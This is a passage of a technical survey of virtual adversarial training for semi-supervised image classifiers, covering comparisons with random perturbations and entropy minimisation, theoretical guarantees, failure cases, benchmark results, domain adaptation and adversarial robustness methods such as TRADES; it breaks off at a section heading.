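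RPT penalises the sum of the eigenvalues, while VAT penalises the largest, and a larger radius doesn't change this. Suppose one model has eigenvalues 4, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 1, 1, 1 and 1. RPT penalises both models equally, while VAT penalises the first model four times as much as the second. Miyato and colleagues argue that a model that is too sensitive in one direction needs smoothing in that direction, and that smoothing equally in all directions leaves it more sensitive in that direction than in others.

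This cannot be the whole explanation, because RPT and VAT also performed differently on two-class problems, where H has at most one non-zero eigenvalue and the largest eigenvalue therefore equals the sum. In 2015 experiments with 16 training points, Miyato and colleagues found that VAT learned a convincing boundary on both the "Moons" data, where each class follows a crescent, and the "Circles" data, while RPT did so only on "Moons". The difference must come from either the randomness of RPT's directions or a radius too large for the quadratic approximation.

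The 2017 paper tests the first of these explanations. Random directions make the gradient of the smoothness term noisier, which could slow or destabilise learning. Miyato and colleagues measured this noise as the standard deviation of the gradient divided by the length of its mean. On MNIST it was up to three times as large for RPT as for VAT. Averaging over nine independent samples divides a standard deviation by three, so they used nine random perturbations per RPT update and averaged the gradients. They also set RPT's α to 7, the best value they could find, and kept VAT's at 1. RPT's gradient was then no noisier than VAT's at the start of training, but RPT still performed worse.

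Lower noise alone therefore does not explain VAT's advantage. The test is less conclusive about the eigenvalues, because both methods used a radius of 2, which worked best for VAT. At that radius, the quadratic approximation implies that RPT would need an α between 87 and 784 to match the size of VAT's penalty on a ten-class problem. RPT also did worse than VAT on MNIST when its radius was tuned separately, but that comparison did not use averaging. Miyato and colleagues report no experiment that combines averaging with a radius tuned for RPT.

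### Entropy minimisation

A model that gives every class the same probability everywhere is perfectly smooth but never confident. Entropy minimisation encourages confidence by adding the average entropy of the outputs to the training loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N_l+N_u}\sum_{x}\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x).$$

The entropy is 0.69 when a prediction is split evenly between two classes and zero when it is completely certain, so this term favours confident predictions on unlabelled inputs. A continuous classifier is uncertain near its boundary, so the term also tends to push the boundary away from the data.

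Entropy minimisation can fail without smoothness. Shu and colleagues explain that a flexible network can be confident at each training input but change its prediction abruptly right beside it. The entropy at the training inputs is then low, even though the decision boundary runs through the cluster. VAT penalises this abrupt change. Neither term stops the model from confidently assigning every input to one class, so the labelled loss has to prevent this.

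The entropy term's gradient also changes the model's output on the clean input, which VAT treats as a fixed target.

Shu and colleagues measured what VAT adds to entropy minimisation in domain adaptation, where the labelled images come from one dataset and the unlabelled ones from another. The table shows accuracies on the unlabelled dataset. All the models in it also use domain adversarial training, which makes the network's features for the two datasets hard to tell apart. STL-10 is another set of photographs with ten classes.

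| Labelled → unlabelled | Neither term | Entropy only | Entropy and VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.6% | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 68.3% | 83.1% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 78.1% | 79.1% | 78.3% |

Adding VAT to entropy minimisation improved results on six of the seven pairs of datasets, all but the one in the last row. The experiment did not test VAT without the entropy term, so it does not show what that term adds to VAT.

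Adding the entropy term to VAT reduced the error on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point in Miyato and colleagues' experiments, and by 0.7 points in a reimplementation in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018). But *Virtual Adversarial Training in Feature Space to Improve Unsupervised Video Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports no improvement from adding it on video. The paper suggests that entropy minimisation makes the model confident about each point without necessarily placing the boundary in a sparse region, and that VAT alone already produces confident predictions inside clusters.

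### What has been proved

Kim and colleagues also give a guarantee for an idealised version of VAT. They consider only inputs where the most probable class leads the next by more than a margin a, and measure how often some perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. (They write "for all" perturbations in their formula, but that would include the zero perturbation and make the measure zero for every classifier, so they must mean "for some".) Among the classifiers that minimise this measure, they choose the one with the fewest errors on n labelled inputs.

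Let δ be the share of inputs where the lead is a or less. If δ and the radius are small enough, the chosen classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, with probability at least

$$1 - c_2\,e^{-c_1 n/2},$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. The exponential reflects how few labels it takes to name a cluster. With two equally common clusters and eight randomly drawn labels, the chance that all eight come from the same cluster is only 0.8%. The result assumes full knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, and the proposition gives no values for the constants, so it does not say how many labels a real problem needs.

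*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives a more detailed theory of a "student" classifier that learns from an earlier classifier's pseudo-labels while keeping its predictions consistent under perturbation. Two inputs are neighbours if allowed perturbations of each can produce the same point. A perfectly consistent classifier must give neighbours the same label.

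Their main assumption is expansion. Let P_i(V) be the share of class i that lies in a set V, and N(V) the set of all neighbours of V. The class has (a, c)-expansion if every V with P_i(V) ≤ a satisfies

$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}.$$

In words, any small part of the class has a neighbourhood at least c times as large, so no part is cut off from the rest. The guarantee for pseudo-labels requires three conditions:

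- The pseudo-labels are wrong on less than a third of every class.
- Sets up to the size of the largest class error expand by a factor of more than 3.
- At most a small share μ of inputs can change their true class under an allowed perturbation.

The student minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency under perturbation. Its error then satisfies

$$\text{student error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,(\text{pseudo-label error}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu ,$$

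where c is the expansion factor or the reciprocal of the largest class error, whichever is smaller. If the pseudo-labels are wrong on 10% of each class, the expansion factor is 6 and μ is 0.1%, the bound is 4.24%. With c = 3 the first term equals the original error, so the bound promises no improvement.

We can use the same numbers to see why the errors shrink. Suppose a perfectly consistent student repeats the wrong pseudo-labels on 5% of a class. The neighbourhood of that 5% covers at least 30% of the class, and the student must be wrong on all of it. At most 10% of the class has wrong pseudo-labels, so the student contradicts correct ones on at least 20%. If it classified the 5% correctly instead, it would contradict the pseudo-labels on only that 5%, so the minimiser does not repeat the mistake.

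Wei and colleagues also prove that consistency can recover the classes without labels or pseudo-labels if every set of up to half a class expands by a factor c greater than 1 and the classes are well enough separated. The classifier must also assign enough inputs to each class, which rules out putting everything in one. Its error is at most μ times the larger of 2 and c/(c − 1), but matching the classes to their names still requires labels.

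Expansion can hold without compact clusters separated by wide gaps. For Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with variance 1/d in each dimension, Wei and colleagues prove expansion by a factor of 1.5 at a radius of 1/(2√d). With 3,072 dimensions, this radius is about 0.009, while two random inputs of the same class are typically about 1.4 apart. Training images are therefore almost never neighbours of one another, so expansion has to hold for the whole population of possible images. To check whether this is plausible, Wei and colleagues searched the images that the generator BigGAN could produce. They found correctly classified images close to misclassified ones, while the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away.

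The theory is meant to help explain VAT, among other methods, but it describes VAT only loosely. It counts changes in the predicted label under the exact worst perturbation, while VAT measures the KL divergence under an approximate one. The theory also assumes that training finds the best classifier, whereas VAT trains on targets that change at every step.

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends this line of work by proving that consistency training can improve on a given set of pseudo-labels even when the goal is not a simple average over examples. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) extends it to graphs built from data augmentation.

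### When the premises fail

Classes can overlap so much that there is no gap between them. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0, where it misclassifies 16% of inputs, but inputs are also densest there (the density is 0.242, compared with 0.226 at either mean). Smoothness then pushes the boundary away from the best position. Kim and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case unless δ is small.

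Clusters can also fail to match the labels. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel of an image using the patch around it. *Semi-supervised semantic segmentation needs strong, varied perturbations* (French, Laine and colleagues, 2019) examined this task on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. Two patches centred on neighbouring pixels on either side of a class boundary were only about a third as far apart as a patch and its closest match of the same class in another image, so no sparse region separated the classes.

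French and colleagues reproduced the problem in two dimensions with random perturbations. The boundary settled in the gap when one separated the classes, but when the unlabelled points were evenly spread, the consistency loss did "more harm than good" because it flattened the output across the true boundary.

The cluster assumption can hold for one representation of the data and fail for another, so it matters how distance is measured. *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Consistency Training* (2020) found that sparse regions followed the class boundaries in a trained network's hidden features but not in the raw pixels.

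Unlabelled data may also include classes the classifier has no label for. Oliver and colleagues trained networks to recognise six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, using 400 labelled images of each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and they varied how many of those four were among the six. When enough of the four were outside the six, using the unlabelled images gave worse results than leaving them out. Retuning the methods for each mixture might have narrowed the gap, but they did not do this.

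Perturbations can make an input unnatural or change its true class. French and colleagues recommend perturbations that rarely cross the true class boundary and still produce plausible inputs. VAT does not ensure either. It is designed to move inputs towards the model's current boundary, which is close to the true one if the model is good. On CIFAR-10, even the best-performing radius produced almost unrecognisable images. Performance fell at larger radii, which Miyato and colleagues attribute to smoothing the output over "unnatural" images.

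A model's early mistakes can reinforce themselves because its own predictions are the targets. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the boundary starts at −2.5, with most of class A on the wrong side. Moving it further left, to −3, lowers the average smoothness loss from 0.117 to 0.085. Only the labelled input at −3 counteracts this shift.

Shu and colleagues saw a related failure when they continued training without the labelled loss, minimising only the smoothness and entropy terms on the unlabelled dataset. With STL-10 as the labelled dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unlabelled one, accuracy began to fall immediately. They prevented this by adding a penalty that kept each new version of the classifier close to the previous one.

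## How well has it worked in semi-supervised learning, and where does it stand now?

In 2015 and 2017, VAT achieved some of the lowest published error rates for image classifiers trained with few labels. Methods that alter images in more natural ways have since achieved lower error rates. Researchers still use VAT as one term in larger training objectives, where its contribution is often hard to separate from the other terms'.

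### Handwritten digits

In 2015, Miyato and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with labels for only a small part of the data. The networks received each image as a list of pixel values, with no information about which pixels were neighbours.

| Labelled digits | Test error, labelled data only | Test error, VAT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.98% | 2.33% |
| 600 | 9.16% | 1.39% |
| 1,000 | 7.25% | 1.36% |
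| 3,000 | 4.32% | 1.25% |

With 100 labels, VAT had a lower error than the ordinary network had with 3,000. The ladder network, an earlier method that learns to remove noise from its own hidden layers, did better still, reaching an error of 1.06% with 100 labels.

The same paper tested VAT with 1,000 labels on SVHN and on NORB, a set of greyscale images of objects in five categories. VAT reduced the error from 43.21% to 24.63% on SVHN and from 20.00% to 9.88% on NORB. These errors are high by later standards, partly because the networks were trained on shrunken images and ignored the arrangement of the pixels.

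In 2017, Miyato and colleagues used a deeper network on MNIST, added noise to its hidden units and trained it for longer. VAT's error fell to 1.36% with 100 labels, compared with 0.64% with all 60,000. They also tested random perturbation training (RPT), which shows how much the choice of perturbation direction matters.

| Labelled digits | RPT | VAT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.81% (± 1.30) | 1.36% (± 0.03) |
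| 1,000 | 1.58% (± 0.54) | 1.27% (± 0.11) |

With 100 labels, RPT made five times as many errors as VAT. With 1,000 labels, the gap was smaller than the variation between RPT's runs, of which there were only three.

These results used more than 100 labels, because Miyato and colleagues chose the radius using a separate validation set of 1,000 labelled digits. The radius also seems to need retuning when the number of labels changes. In 2015 they searched radii between 0.2 and 0.4 for 100 labels, but between 1.5 and 2.5 for the larger labelled sets.

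### Colour photographs

The best-known results come from the 2017 experiments on SVHN with 1,000 labels and CIFAR-10 with 4,000. Miyato and colleagues used a small and a large convolutional network, both of which use the arrangement of the pixels. Some runs also used data augmentation, randomly shifting the training images by up to two pixels and, for CIFAR-10, mirroring them.

| Network and augmentation | Method | SVHN error | CIFAR-10 error |
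|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | RPT | 8.41% | 18.56% |
| Small, none | VAT | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| Large, none | Π-model | 5.43% | 16.55% |
| Large, none | VAT | 5.77% | 14.18% |
| Large, none | VAT and entropy minimisation | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Large, shifts and mirroring | Π-model | 4.82% | 12.36% |
| Large, shifts and mirroring | VAT | 5.42% | 11.36% |
| Large, shifts and mirroring | VAT and entropy minimisation | 3.86% | 10.55% |

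The Π-model penalises differences between a network's outputs for two randomly altered copies of the same image. Its figures come from its original paper. On SVHN it had a lower error than VAT alone, with or without augmentation, so VAT beat it only with the entropy term added. On CIFAR-10, VAT had the lower error even without that term.

Miyato and colleagues write that, with data augmentation, VAT alone outperformed every other method they listed on CIFAR-10. But their table includes a slightly lower error, 11.29%, for a method that also rotated, stretched and sheared the images. The difference is well within the variation between runs.

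Augmentation reduced VAT's error on CIFAR-10 by 2.8 points, more than the larger network (0.7) or the entropy term (about 1). Miyato and colleagues concluded that VAT and augmentation have largely separate effects and work well together.

These semi-supervised tables include RPT only for the small network, where VAT's error was 1.6 points lower than RPT's on SVHN and 3.7 points lower on CIFAR-10. The gap was smaller when labels were plentiful. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and the large network, the error was 6.67% with neither method, 6.30% with RPT and 5.81% with VAT.

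### The same network for every method

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the networks, augmentation and amount of tuning differ. The 2017 results for photographs also lack a baseline trained only on the labelled images, so they do not show how much the unlabelled images helped. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues proposed a protocol in which every method uses the same network and training procedure.

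Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, reran the main methods under that protocol. With each method, they trained a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, for 500,000 steps with light augmentation, and they repeated every experiment five times.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.35% | 12.33% |
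| Π-model | 16.24% | 7.81% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.77% | 6.48% |
| Pseudo-labels | 14.78% | 7.26% |
| VAT and entropy minimisation | 13.68% | 5.32% |

Mean Teacher trains a network to match the predictions of a running average of its own earlier versions. The pseudo-label method trains a network on its own confident predictions.

VAT with entropy minimisation had the lowest error on both datasets, and it had also performed best in Oliver and colleagues' comparison. Using the unlabelled images removed about a third of the errors on CIFAR-10 and more than half on SVHN. The lead over pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 was only 1.1 points, and some of it may be due to the entropy term.

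The protocol still uses more labels than the table suggests. Suzuki and Sato held out 5,000 labelled images for validation on CIFAR-10 and 7,326 on SVHN, and used them to choose which saved version of each network to test. Someone with only 1,000 labels could not do this. The unlabelled images also came only from the labelled classes, which avoids the harm that Oliver and colleagues found when unlabelled images came from other classes.

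### Choosing the radius and the weight

At small radii, only the product αε² matters, so doubling the radius ε has the same effect as quadrupling the weight α. At larger radii, raising α increases the penalty for changes in the model's output within the same neighbourhood, while raising ε enlarges the neighbourhood.

The earlier one-dimensional example, with class A from −3 to −1, class B from 1 to 3 and the boundary at 0, shows the difference. At the labelled input 1, a steep logistic regression with slope 4 gives class B a probability of 98%, while a flatter one with slope 1 gives it 73%.

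| α | ε | αε² | Total loss, slope 4 | Total loss, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The last two rows have the same αε² but favour different models. At a radius of 0.5, no perturbation reaches the boundary, and the confident model has the lower total loss even with nine times the weight on the smoothness loss. At a radius of 1.5, perturbations move the inputs at −1 and 1 across the boundary. The smoothness loss then penalises a confident model for having its boundary in the right place, so the flatter, less certain model has the lower total.

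Miyato and colleagues fixed α at 1 because it had worked best on MNIST, where they tried radii of 1, 2 and 3. They recommend searching for the best combination of α and radius when the radius is large, so a different α might have done better on CIFAR-10, where they used much larger radii.

Suzuki and Sato saw the cost of too large a radius in their own experiments. Raising ε from 6 to 10 on CIFAR-10 increased VAT's error from 13.68% to 14.31%. They could avoid the damage by starting near zero and increasing the radius during training. At a fraction t of the way through the increase, the radius was

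$$\epsilon(t) = \epsilon_{\max}\, e^{-5(1-t)^2}.$$

With a maximum of 10, the radius starts at 0.07 and reaches 2.9 halfway through. The error fell to 13.26%, slightly lower than with a fixed radius of 6.

Their explanation is that VAT always scales the perturbation to the full length ε, so it tests only the surface of the ball around each image, while a growing radius also tests the inside. Another possibility is that large perturbations do less harm late in training, when the model's predictions are more reliable targets. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

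### From added noise to transformed images

Even with a well-chosen radius ε, VAT is limited because it encourages similar predictions only within a distance ε of each image. If two images of the same class are more than 2ε apart, their neighbourhoods do not overlap, and VAT does not directly link their predictions. A larger ε extends the neighbourhood in every direction, including towards other classes.

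Transforming the image avoids some of this problem. Turning a photograph of a car by a few degrees changes thousands of pixel values, so the new image can be far from the original in the L2 norm, but it still shows a car. Suzuki and Sato therefore replaced the added perturbation with a transformation f whose settings φ the algorithm chooses:

$$\phi_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\phi\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid f_\phi(x))\big).$$

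If f adds φ to the image, φ is the virtual adversarial perturbation. The general method is called RAT, for regularisation based on adversarial transformations.

Power iteration also works here if f is differentiable in φ and some setting of φ leaves the image unchanged. Let φ be zero at that setting, and let A be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to φ. To second order, the divergence is ½φᵀ(AᵀHA)φ, where H is the input Fisher matrix. An affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, scale and shear an image, has only six parameters, so the search for the worst case takes place in six dimensions instead of 3,072.

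In the next table, every adversarial version also includes VAT's noise. A thin plate spline is a smooth warp controlled by a grid of 16 points, and a flow field can move each pixel separately.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 error | SVHN error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise alone (VAT) | 13.68% | 5.32% |
| With rescaled colour channels | 14.33% | 5.19% |
| With a flow field | 14.27% | 4.93% |
| With a thin plate spline | 13.06% | 4.12% |
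| With an affine transformation | 11.70% | 3.10% |
| Random noise and a random affine transformation | 12.71% | 6.06% |

The affine transformation, which has the fewest settings, did best of the three spatial transformations. Suzuki and Sato think this is because it keeps straight lines straight and so preserves an object's structure, while a flow field can break it up. This is plausible, but the tuning may also have favoured the affine version. They searched a range of sizes for each transformation. The best affine size lay inside its range, but the best sizes for the other three lay at the ends of theirs, so better values may exist outside those ranges.

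The random version in the last row separates the effect of the type of transformation from the effect of searching for the worst one. On CIFAR-10, random transformations had an error about one point lower than VAT, and choosing them adversarially lowered it by another point. On SVHN, random transformations did worse than VAT, but choosing them adversarially cut their error almost in half. Natural transformations and adversarial choice therefore both helped, but how much each helped depended on the dataset.

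The difference was largest when labels were very scarce. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, RAT had an error of 36.31%, compared with 50.20% for the best earlier method, VAT included. VAT can work with few labels, since it had done well with only 100 on MNIST. One likely reason it did worse on CIFAR-10 is that photographs of one class vary much more than images of one digit, and a ball around each image covers little of that variation.

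### How augmentation methods overtook VAT

MixMatch, a method from 2019, combines consistent predictions under augmentation with pseudo-labels and mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. Suzuki and Sato report that it beat RAT on CIFAR-10, where RAT had beaten VAT. On SVHN, RAT matched or beat MixMatch.

Suzuki and Sato caution that the comparison with MixMatch is not quite fair, because they did not follow two of MixMatch's evaluation practices. MixMatch's developers tested a running average of the network's weights and reported the median error of the last 20 saved versions.

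Two later methods, UDA and FixMatch, use much stronger, random distortions instead of VAT's adversarial perturbations. FixMatch makes a prediction on a lightly altered image and, if the model is confident enough, uses it as the pseudo-label for a heavily distorted copy. Both methods keep VAT's principle that small or harmless changes should not alter the prediction.

The usual explanation for augmentation's success is that it uses human knowledge about images. A person knows that a mirrored car is still a car, but the gradient of a half-trained network doesn't contain that information. The need for such knowledge also limits where these methods apply. Miyato and colleagues mirrored the photographs in CIFAR-10 but not the house numbers in SVHN, since a mirrored digit may no longer be the same digit. They call it a strong assumption that a deformation never changes the label. The other methods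 in their augmented comparison needed this assumption, but VAT did not. This makes VAT most attractive for data where nobody knows which changes leave the label unchanged.

### Domain adaptation

VAT is also still used in domain adaptation. Shu and colleagues combined it with entropy minimisation and domain adversarial training in a method called VADA, and their ablation of VADA remains one of the clearer measurements of what VAT contributes. Their second method, DIRT-T, starts from a VADA model and continues training on the unlabelled dataset alone.

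DIRT-T is still competitive on some data. *CPDA* (Ott and Mutschler, 2026) compared it with 29 other methods on sensor recordings. In each test, the classifier was trained with labels from one person and tested on another. The HHAR dataset contains movements recorded by phones and watches, and the EEG dataset contains brain recordings from different stages of sleep. The table shows the accuracy on the new person for three types of network, averaged over all pairs of people and five repetitions.

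| Method | HHAR, CNN | HHAR, ResNet18 | HHAR, TCN | EEG, CNN | EEG, ResNet18 | EEG, TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adversarial training | 76.91% | 63.21% | 73.16% | 73.09% | 52.54% | 46.30% |
| AdaMatch | 76.83% | 64.07% | 77.43% | 72.79% | 50.97% | 51.01% |
| DIRT-T | 80.11% | 67.89% | 76.78% | 73.48% | 52.37% | 47.85% |
| CPDA | 81.82% | 67.79% | 77.88% | 74.39% | 53.27% | 46.76% |

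DIRT-T did better than AdaMatch, a more recent method based on confident pseudo-labels, in four of the six columns, and better than plain domain adversarial training in five. With the CNN, the simplest of the networks, DIRT-T had the highest accuracy of all the earlier methods on both datasets. Ott and Mutschler also tested on uWave, a gesture dataset, but those figures need checking. DIRT-T's accuracy and F1 score there are identical to those of one other method with the CNN and two unrelated methods with the TCN, which suggests copying errors.

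Ott and Mutschler's method, CPDA, compares how signals from the two people develop over time and tries to match them class by class. It has no labels for the second person, so it uses pseudo-labels. Ott and Mutschler add VAT, with a weight of 0.1, to make the predictions behind those pseudo-labels more stable.

CPDA was more accurate than DIRT-T in four of the six columns, but both methods contain VAT, so the comparison gives little evidence about VAT itself. The main results don't include a version of CPDA without VAT. When Ott and Mutschler varied VAT's weight, they tried values from 0.01 to 0.25 but not zero.

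### Radio signals with very few labels

Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the perturbation differently in their radio experiments. Their network first trains without labels, by learning to match two altered versions of the same signal among many other signals. There are no classes at this stage, so the output distribution is over signals, and each signal's probability depends on its computed similarity to the input. The virtual adversarial perturbation is the change to the input that most alters these probabilities. It produces one of the two altered versions, and ordinary distortions such as time shifts and added noise produce the other.

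A classifier then learns from a few labelled signals. In the hardest test, which used only 220 labelled signals in all, the complete system was 6.27 points more accurate than the best earlier method. Zhao and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 43.84% |
| Without the "dynamic-consistency" part | 34.94% |
| With a standard ResNet18 network | 39.45% |
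| With a simpler way of adding expert knowledge | 38.32% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the largest drop, 8.9 points, to removing the virtual adversarial perturbations. But they define the dynamic-consistency part as the perturbations plus an extra loss that keeps the network's representation of the perturbed signal close to that of the original, so the drop measures the combined effect of removing both. None of the versions replaces the adversarial perturbations with random ones of the same size, so the ablation doesn't show how much the choice of direction matters.

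## Does smoothing the outputs make a model robust to attack?

Smoothing a model's outputs can make the model much harder to attack, provided training searches thoroughly for the worst perturbation. A single-step search is enough for VAT's gains in ordinary accuracy, but it gives less protection than a search over many small steps. Training on unlabelled images adds a lot of robustness, especially when each image also has a fixed pseudo-label.

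### Splitting the error in two

A classifier's robust error is the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the radius gives a wrong prediction. Each of these inputs belongs to one of two groups. Either the classifier gets it wrong without any perturbation, or it gets it right and a perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. No input belongs to both groups, so the two shares add up:

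$$\text{robust error} = \text{ordinary error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) named the second term in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. This term counts the correctly classified inputs that lie within the radius of the decision boundary.

The boundary error still depends on labels, because someone has to know which predictions were correct. Counting every input whose prediction can change, whether it was right or wrong, removes that dependence and gives an upper bound:

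$$\text{robust error} \le \text{ordinary error} + \text{share of inputs whose prediction can change}.$$

Suppose a network classifies 85 of 100 images correctly, and an attacker can change 20 of the correct predictions and 12 of the wrong ones. The robust error is 15% + 20% = 35%, and the bound is 15% + 32% = 47%. The bound exceeds the robust error by the share of images that are misclassified and whose predictions the attacker can change, so the two are close when ordinary accuracy is high.

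Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, used this bound to argue for training on unlabelled data. They cite the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which classified 87% of test images correctly but only 46% under attack. Its ordinary error was therefore 13% and its boundary error 41%, about three quarters of the total. The same network had almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images, so its stability around those images did not carry over to new ones. More images should help with that, especially by reducing the boundary error, which can be done without labels.

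### TRADES

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the share of unstable inputs, because a prediction either changes or doesn't. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace this share with a smooth upper bound. Let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the predicted class. If the prediction changes between x and x′, the product f(x)f(x′) is zero or negative, so log₂(1 + e^(−f(x)f(x′))) is at least 1. This function is positive for all other pairs, so its average over the inputs, each paired with its worst x′, is at least the share of unstable inputs.

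For more than two classes they compare output distributions instead, and they describe this extension as a heuristic. The resulting method is TRADES, which minimises

$$-\log p(y\mid x) + \beta \max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+r)\big).$$

The guarantee does not hold for the KL term. A true upper bound would have to be at least 1 whenever the prediction changes, but when two classes are nearly tied, the prediction can change at a divergence far below 1.

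The second term of the TRADES loss is VAT's smoothness loss, and the search for the worst perturbation doesn't use the label. TRADES differs from VAT mainly in how thoroughly it searches for that perturbation and how heavily it weights this loss.

| | VAT (2017) | TRADES on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | L2 | L∞ |
| Search | One power iteration | Ten signed gradient steps with projection |
| Clean output during the weight update | Held fixed | Trained as well |
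| Weight on the smoothness loss | 1 | 1 or 6 |
| Training images | Labelled and unlabelled | Labelled |

TRADES starts its search at the clean image plus slight random noise, because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the clean image. It then takes ten steps of 0.007 within a radius of 0.031. Five steps are enough to reach the edge, which leaves the other five to correct the direction.

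Only the ordinary loss uses labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that the smoothness term could therefore use unlabelled images too, although they used none in their experiments.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

A classifier cannot always be both accurate and stable. Zhang and colleagues give an example with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the correct label alternates every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no ordinary error, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of inputs with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has ordinary and robust errors of 50% each.

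The problem is less severe with photographs, but changing the weight β still raises accuracy on either clean or attacked images while lowering it on the other. These results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack.

| Weight β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised the network's robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered its standard accuracy by 4. Increasing it from 3 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 1 point and lowered standard accuracy by 2. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

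With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy and 84.92% standard accuracy. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with label-based PGD had 47.04% robust accuracy and 87.30% standard accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with an earlier penalty that compares the outputs before and after random Gaussian noise is added to the input. Its standard accuracy was 94.64%, but its robust accuracy was only 0.15%, so smoothness in random directions gave almost no protection against a deliberate attack.

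### Replacing labels with unlabelled images

Uesato and colleagues tested how far unlabelled images can replace labelled ones. On CIFAR-10 they used 4,000 labelled images, up to 32,000 unlabelled images and an L∞ radius of 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 256-level pixel scale. On SVHN they used 1,000 labelled images, 60,000 unlabelled images and a radius of 0.01. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack. They also used another 10,000 labelled images from each dataset for validation, so the experiments needed more labels than the 4,000 and 1,000 listed here.

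They compared two ways of giving an unlabelled image a target:

- Online targets are the model's current outputs, as in VAT, so they change as the model learns.
- Fixed targets are pseudo-labels. A separate network, trained in the ordinary way on the labelled images, labels all the others once, and adversarial training then treats those labels as correct.

Their best method uses both. The table also includes a network trained with all the true labels. The two figures marked "about" for each dataset are calculated from the gaps the paper reports.

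| Training | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | SVHN robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Adapted VAT | about 39.0% | about 81.3% |
| Online targets | about 45.4% | about 82.9% |
| Online and fixed targets | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| All images with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

The combined method came within two points of full supervision on both datasets. Uesato and colleagues claim that it captured over 95% of the improvement from true labels, but by their figures the share is 94% on CIFAR-10 (21.6 points out of 23.0) and 91% on SVHN. They also give percentages of about 98, but these are close to the ratio of the combined method's accuracy to that of full supervision, which isn't a share of the improvement.

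Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.9% when the method had 2,000 labels and 47.7% when it had 1,000. Results were similar in short runs with the L2 norm, which VAT uses. At a radius of 0.435, robust accuracy was 47.3% with the labelled images alone, 66.3% with unlabelled images added and 70.3% with all the labels.

### What the comparison with VAT measures

The 6.4-point gap between online targets and VAT on CIFAR-10 is the most direct evidence that robustness depends on how the perturbation is found. VAT's power iteration is designed for an L2 ball, so Uesato and colleagues replaced it with a single FGSM step of length ε, while their own method took ten PGD steps. They conclude that robustness requires a stronger attack during training than ordinary accuracy does.

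The comparison is therefore between one step and ten under the L∞ norm, and does not include the original 2017 algorithm. The KL divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so the adapted method's single step must start from a random point or follow some other loss, and the paper doesn't specify which.

On SVHN, where the radius was about a third as large, the gap was only 1.6 points. The network is closer to linear over a shorter distance, so one step should come closer to the worst perturbation. The amount of extra searching that training needs probably depends on the radius.

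In the online method, Uesato and colleagues attack the label that the model currently predicts and use the KL divergence only as the training loss. They found that this worked better than attacking by maximising the divergence. If a random starting point happens to make the predicted class more probable, following the gradient of the divergence raises that probability further, which is the wrong direction for an attack.

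They also found that the clean output has to stay fixed during the weight update, unless the images have pseudo-labels. Without either, the network learned to give every class equal probability on every unlabelled image. This output is perfectly smooth, but accuracy on test images was close to chance.

### Why wrong pseudo-labels do little harm

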